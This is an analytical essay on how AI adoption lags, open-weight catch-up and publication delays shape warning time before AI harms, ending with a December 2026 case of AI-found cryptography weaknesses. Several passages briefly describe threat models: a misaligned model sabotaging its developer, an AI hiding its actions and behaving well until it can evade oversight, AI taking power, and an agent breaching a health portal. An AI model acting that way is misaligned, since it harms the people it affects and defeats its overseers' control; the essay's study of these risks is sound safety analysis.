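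Following the same firms through several generations of AI would give better evidence on the final lag. Researchers could record how long each firm takes to reach a fixed level of use with each new model, such as using it in a tenth of work hours, and compare firms with and without experience of the previous generation. If the time fell only for experienced firms, much of the apparent compression would come from work they had already done. If it also fell with each generation for newcomers, in medicine and finance as well as software, modellers would have good reason to let the lag shrink.

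## How much warning time the lags leave

Slow adoption gives people time to see a danger coming if the harm can't happen until AI is in common use. But a few users are enough to cause some harms, and slow adoption can then delay the warning without delaying the harm.

### The arithmetic of warning

Warning time is the interval between a recognised sign of a dangerous capability and the harm that capability could do:

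warning time = (t_h + L_h) − (t_s + L_s)

The dangerous capability exists from time t_h and causes harm after a further delay L_h. A milder capability that serves as a warning sign exists from time t_s, and people who could act on the warning recognise it after a delay L_s.

Suppose the milder capability exists in year 0 and the dangerous one in year 3, when it immediately causes harm. An economic signal, such as a jump in productivity, might appear two years after the milder capability, leaving 1 year of warning. A direct test of the model might take three months, leaving 2.75 years. If the response takes 1.5 years, a government that waits for the economic signal finishes half a year too late, while one that acts on the test has 1.25 years to spare.

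The table changes the time between the two capabilities and the delay before harm.

| Years between the capabilities | Delay before harm | Warning from the economic signal | Warning from the direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 1 year | 2.75 years |
| 1 | None | −1 year | 9 months |
| 3 | 5 years | 6 years | 7.75 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 4 years | 5.75 years |

In the second row, the harm comes a year before the statistics show anything. Even the direct test gives the government only half the time it needs to respond, so it would have to start preparing before it saw any warning sign.

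A lag that delays the warning sign and the harm equally does not change the warning time. Slow adoption therefore adds warning only if it delays the harm more than the sign. If lags shrink as AI improves, the harm may have the shorter lag, and the warning would then be shorter than the time between the capability that produces the sign and the one that produces the harm.

Some harms require broad deployment. AI can't cause mass unemployment until many firms use it for whole jobs, and a flaw in one popular model can't disrupt the banking system until many banks rely on it. The years firms spend integrating AI give people time to notice these problems growing and respond.

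Other harms need only a few users. A criminal gang can attack software with a model that most companies have never heard of. A misaligned model in internal use could sabotage its developer's work before any customer has access. These harms also take some time, since an attacker has to plan and a would-be bioterrorist needs laboratory skills, but that time depends little on how quickly hospitals and law firms adopt AI.

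### Economic growth as an alarm

Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Such a takeoff would give very clear warning, because output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, several times its usual rate. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that a slightly less capable AI would come before an incredibly powerful one and would already transform the economy. People would then notice that something extraordinary was happening before the most dangerous systems appeared.

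Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, answered the essay line by line in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He expected growth to continue at about its normal rate until the world abruptly ended, with no four-year doubling first.

Yudkowsky argues that small technical differences can have large effects. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano responds that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies build AI to be useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can produce a large gain in general ability, and that nobody has shown AI will avoid such a jump.

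He also expects regulation and reluctance to adopt AI to hold back the economic effects of ordinary systems until one is capable enough to get around these barriers. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, for example, so an AI that did it in an hour would barely speed up the vaccine's arrival. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing also has a reason to behave well until it can hide everything, so its behaviour might give little warning.

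So far, each of them looks right about a different part of the path. AI's measured abilities have risen fairly steadily, much as Christiano expected, but executives report only small productivity gains from them. If both patterns continue, economic growth could fail to provide warning even without a sudden jump in capability.

Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, made a more general objection in his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe, which could come before growth accelerates. For example, a company could lose control of a model it was using only for research while national output grew at its usual 2 percent.

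AI might become able to disempower humanity without much economic warning. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that this would happen before AI's economic impact reached $3 trillion a year, not counting the work AI does inside AI research. He called the estimate "especially non-robust", even compared with his other guesses.

He thought three things could cause this: a fast capability takeoff, long deployment lags, and companies prioritizing building better models over selling existing ones. He gave it a low probability because $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be capable of more than 60 percent, and probably more than 85 percent, before it could take over. He also expected developers to train AI to earn money while trying to stop it from seizing power.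 He thought AI was unlikely to be able to do all cognitive tasks before 2030, which left years for the economic impact to build up.

That last reason has weakened since 2023, because the AI Futures Project now sees a substantial chance of such AI before 2028. Meanwhile, American workers estimate that generative AI saves them 2.2 percent of their work hours. At average pay, that time is worth roughly $350 billion a year, assuming that firms put every saved hour to good use. Other countries and other kinds of AI would add to this, but the total is probably still well short of $3 trillion. By Davidson's reasoning, the chance should now be higher than 15 percent.

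There is also no good growth threshold for raising an alarm. Nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until the four years are over. A lower threshold would give more notice but also more false alarms. World output grew by about 6 percent in 2021, for example, because countries were recovering from the pandemic. The productivity J-curve could also hide AI's effects on growth just when firms are investing most heavily in AI.

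Growth and employment statistics are still worth watching for harms that spread through the economy, such as job losses, because those harms and the statistics have similar lags. The statistics are a poor guide to what a few people could do with the newest model.

### Direct signs

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson proposed signs that a company could look for internally. He was concerned with AI that automates AI research and makes software progress ten times as fast, where software means everything except added computing. One year would then bring ten years of gains in training efficiency at the recent rate, roughly a 10,000-fold improvement, which he compared to going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4.

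He suggested that companies track whether software progress is accelerating, test whether models can complete hard AI research tasks on their own, and use surveys and randomised trials to measure how much AI raises their staff's productivity. Companies should have outside oversight and strong information security in place before these signs appear, because a company that waits for them uses up part of its warning time building its defences.

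These signs don't depend on adoption elsewhere, but outsiders can see them only if the company shares its data. For example, METR needed eleven weeks of access to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic. Without such access, outsiders have to rely on slower signs.

One such lag is the delay between training a model and releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so most outsiders couldn't test it until seven months after it was trained. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a seven-month delay means outsiders are testing a model with only about a quarter of the time horizon of the company's newest one. Companies use part of this period for safety testing, so releasing models sooner would be a poor remedy. Giving outside evaluators access before release shortens the delay without exposing the public to an untested product.

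Academic papers are slower still. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluated language models. For each, she counted the days between the release of the newest model tested and the paper's publication.

| Year of publication | Median age of the newest model tested | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 69% |
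| 2024 | 482 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 92% |
| 2026, to November | 531 days | 97% |

A successor here means any later model from the same developer or model line, even if it is no better at the task. The percentages exclude models for which Gabashvili could not identify a successor.

Faster peer review would remove only part of the delay. Among 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model tested was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. In papers posted online without peer review, the median age was 218 days. Some researchers may have chosen old models because they were cheap or familiar, so these ages may overstate how long the research took.

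*Frontier Lag* measures the same problem in capability instead of days. On an index from Epoch AI, the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from a cheaper tier.

Those figures depend heavily on estimated dates, because only 18 percent of the papers available in full stated their test dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. That gap may be closer to the truth, or researchers who report their dates may also take more care to test current models. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested, so a legislator who read them could easily underestimate what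 AI can do.

In the example with capabilities three years apart, a government that relied on academic papers with a delay of 531 days would have about 1.55 years of warning, barely more than the 1.5 years it needs to respond. That delay is counted from the model's release, so if the company had already used the model internally for seven months, the total delay would be about two years, as long as the delay for the economic signal. Developers and government institutes test for dangerous capabilities much sooner, so the delay mainly affects people who have no access to their results.

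Incidents can also give warning if someone reports them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". The delay of about three months is much shorter than that of an academic paper, but it is as long as the whole delay assumed for the direct test, and the warning sign was a breach that had already happened on a real system.

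### The interval before open-weight models catch up

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Users can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block users. So for many kinds of misuse, L_h is roughly the time until an open-weight model can do what the frontier model did first.

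In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Both figures compare released models, so they leave out any time a company uses a model internally before release. If a company uses a model internally for seven months and open-weight models match it three months after its release, the full interval is ten months. Defenders can use the first seven months only if the company tells them what the model can do.

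Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls so fast that permanently restricting access to it would require increasingly intrusive controls. She argues that governments and companies should instead use the buffer to make society more resilient.

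This should work well for some threats. If a new model is good at finding holes in software, its developer can give it to the people who maintain important programs, and they can fix many of the holes before criminals have an equally good model. Programmers can write a fix in days. Installing it may take months for a hospital's equipment, but much of that work could still fit into a ten-month buffer. Ten months would be too short to stockpile vaccines or replace equipment across an industry.

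Defences have adoption lags too, and a slow economy is slow to adopt them. When a few users are enough to cause a harm, slow adoption makes things worse by delaying both the economic signal and the protection.

The buffer also ends early if somebody steals the model or secretly builds an equally capable one. Open-weight releases are at least public, so defenders know when the buffer has ended.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

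On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government first, and they did not say which algorithms are affected, how the attacks work or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

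Three US agencies had already made the discoveries public on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day, one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to new encryption.

Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi, cars and city power grids as depending on cryptography. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library. Valsorda thinks the likely target is 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common method, and that the attack needs no quantum computer. This is an inference from the NSA's advice, and neither company has confirmed it.

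Replacements exist. Cryptographers have spent years preparing post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics because a large quantum computer could break the older methods. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets civilian cryptographic standards, says it remains confident in the new ones.

In terms of the formula, this case is unusual because the sign and the dangerous capability are the same thing. The test showed that a model could find the weaknesses by finding them. With t_s equal to t_h, warning time reduces to

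L_h − L_s

Warning time is the time a hostile actor takes to make the same discovery and use it, minus the time defenders take to hear of it.

L_s was short for the two companies and the government, but at least a month for everyone else, if a news report about the research is right. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic's cryptography research has been on hold since October at the NSA's request. If the findings prompted the pause, Anthropic had them by the end of October, and the public didn't hear about them until December.

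Nobody outside the companies can estimate L_h confidently, but it may not be long. Two companies made such discoveries independently within a few months of each other, which suggests that a third with similar models could do so soon. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge this, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. These measures should delay attackers who rely on those models, but not a foreign laboratory with its own models.

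Two models found the problem before either had a paying customer, but the response is slow because the solution has to be deployed to nearly every bank, website, phone and car.

| Who | Earlier plan for the switch | Plan now | Time left from early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites | 2029 | End of 2027 | About 13 months |
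| Users of the US civilian standards | Phase-out between 2030 and 2035 | Faster timetable promised | Unknown |

The organisations with the shortest deadlines are among the best prepared. Cloudflare has worked on post-quantum cryptography for almost a decade and still needs another year (Cloudflare, 2026). A hospital that starts now will probably need much longer.

According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73 percent of the connections people make to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum protection when the two computers agree on a secret key. But a secure connection also needs a certificate to prove that the website is genuine, and those certificates still use the old methods.

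The difference follows the pattern of adoption elsewhere. A few browser makers and hosting companies can upgrade key agreement for millions of users without their noticing. New certificates require the organisations that issue them, the browsers that check them and the websites that use them to change together. The new signatures are also larger. One common version takes about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve signature. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a million public web addresses between July 2025 and March 2026 and found that adoption was uneven across sectors and certificates lagged behind key agreement.

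Key agreement came first for a good reason. An attacker has to forge a certificate while the connection is taking place, but can record encrypted traffic now and read it years later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this. For recorded traffic, the harm depends on how long the information stays sensitive, as the cryptographer Michele Mosca pointed out in a simple rule:

years of exposed traffic = secrecy needed + time to switch − time until the attack works

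Suppose medical records have to stay secret for ten years, a hospital needs three years to switch encryption methods, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in two years. Everything the hospital sent over the past eight years would still be sensitive when the attack became possible, and it would keep sending vulnerable records for another three years, for a total of 11 years of exposed traffic (10 + 3 − 2). Switching in one year would only reduce the total to nine, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an attacker already has.

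Keeping the findings secret gives organisations more time, because publishing the attacks would let attackers use them before most organisations could switch algorithms. But secrecy also makes the switch harder to plan. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that people are panicking without solid information. He fears a rushed upgrade as large as the Year 2000 software repairs but without the years of planning, which could take down important systems. An organisation that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't fix the most urgent systems first, and may work for months on ones that were safe.

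A partial warning also helps attackers. Before December, few had reason to think there was a practical weakness to find. Now they know that AI found one, and Valsorda's analysis shows how much an expert can infer from official advice. The formula has fixed values for t_h and L_h, but in a case like this the warning itself can shorten the time left.

The NSA's response could affect the next warning. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that possible rules include security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limits on what commercial AI users can do. Faisal adds that the NSA wants to see significant findings first. Such rules could slow the spread of new attacks if American companies are well ahead, but if rivals are close behind, a long pause would mostly stop defenders from finding weaknesses while attackers continue. The cryptographer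 Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite, takes the second view. The independent discoveries by two companies fit that view better, but both companies are American, so the discoveries don't show how far behind foreign laboratories are.

Defenders have more control over their own response time than over an attacker's progress. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system around it. A bank that can change its encryption with a software update might be able to respond to the next discovery within weeks, while a bank whose card readers have the algorithm built in has to replace every reader.
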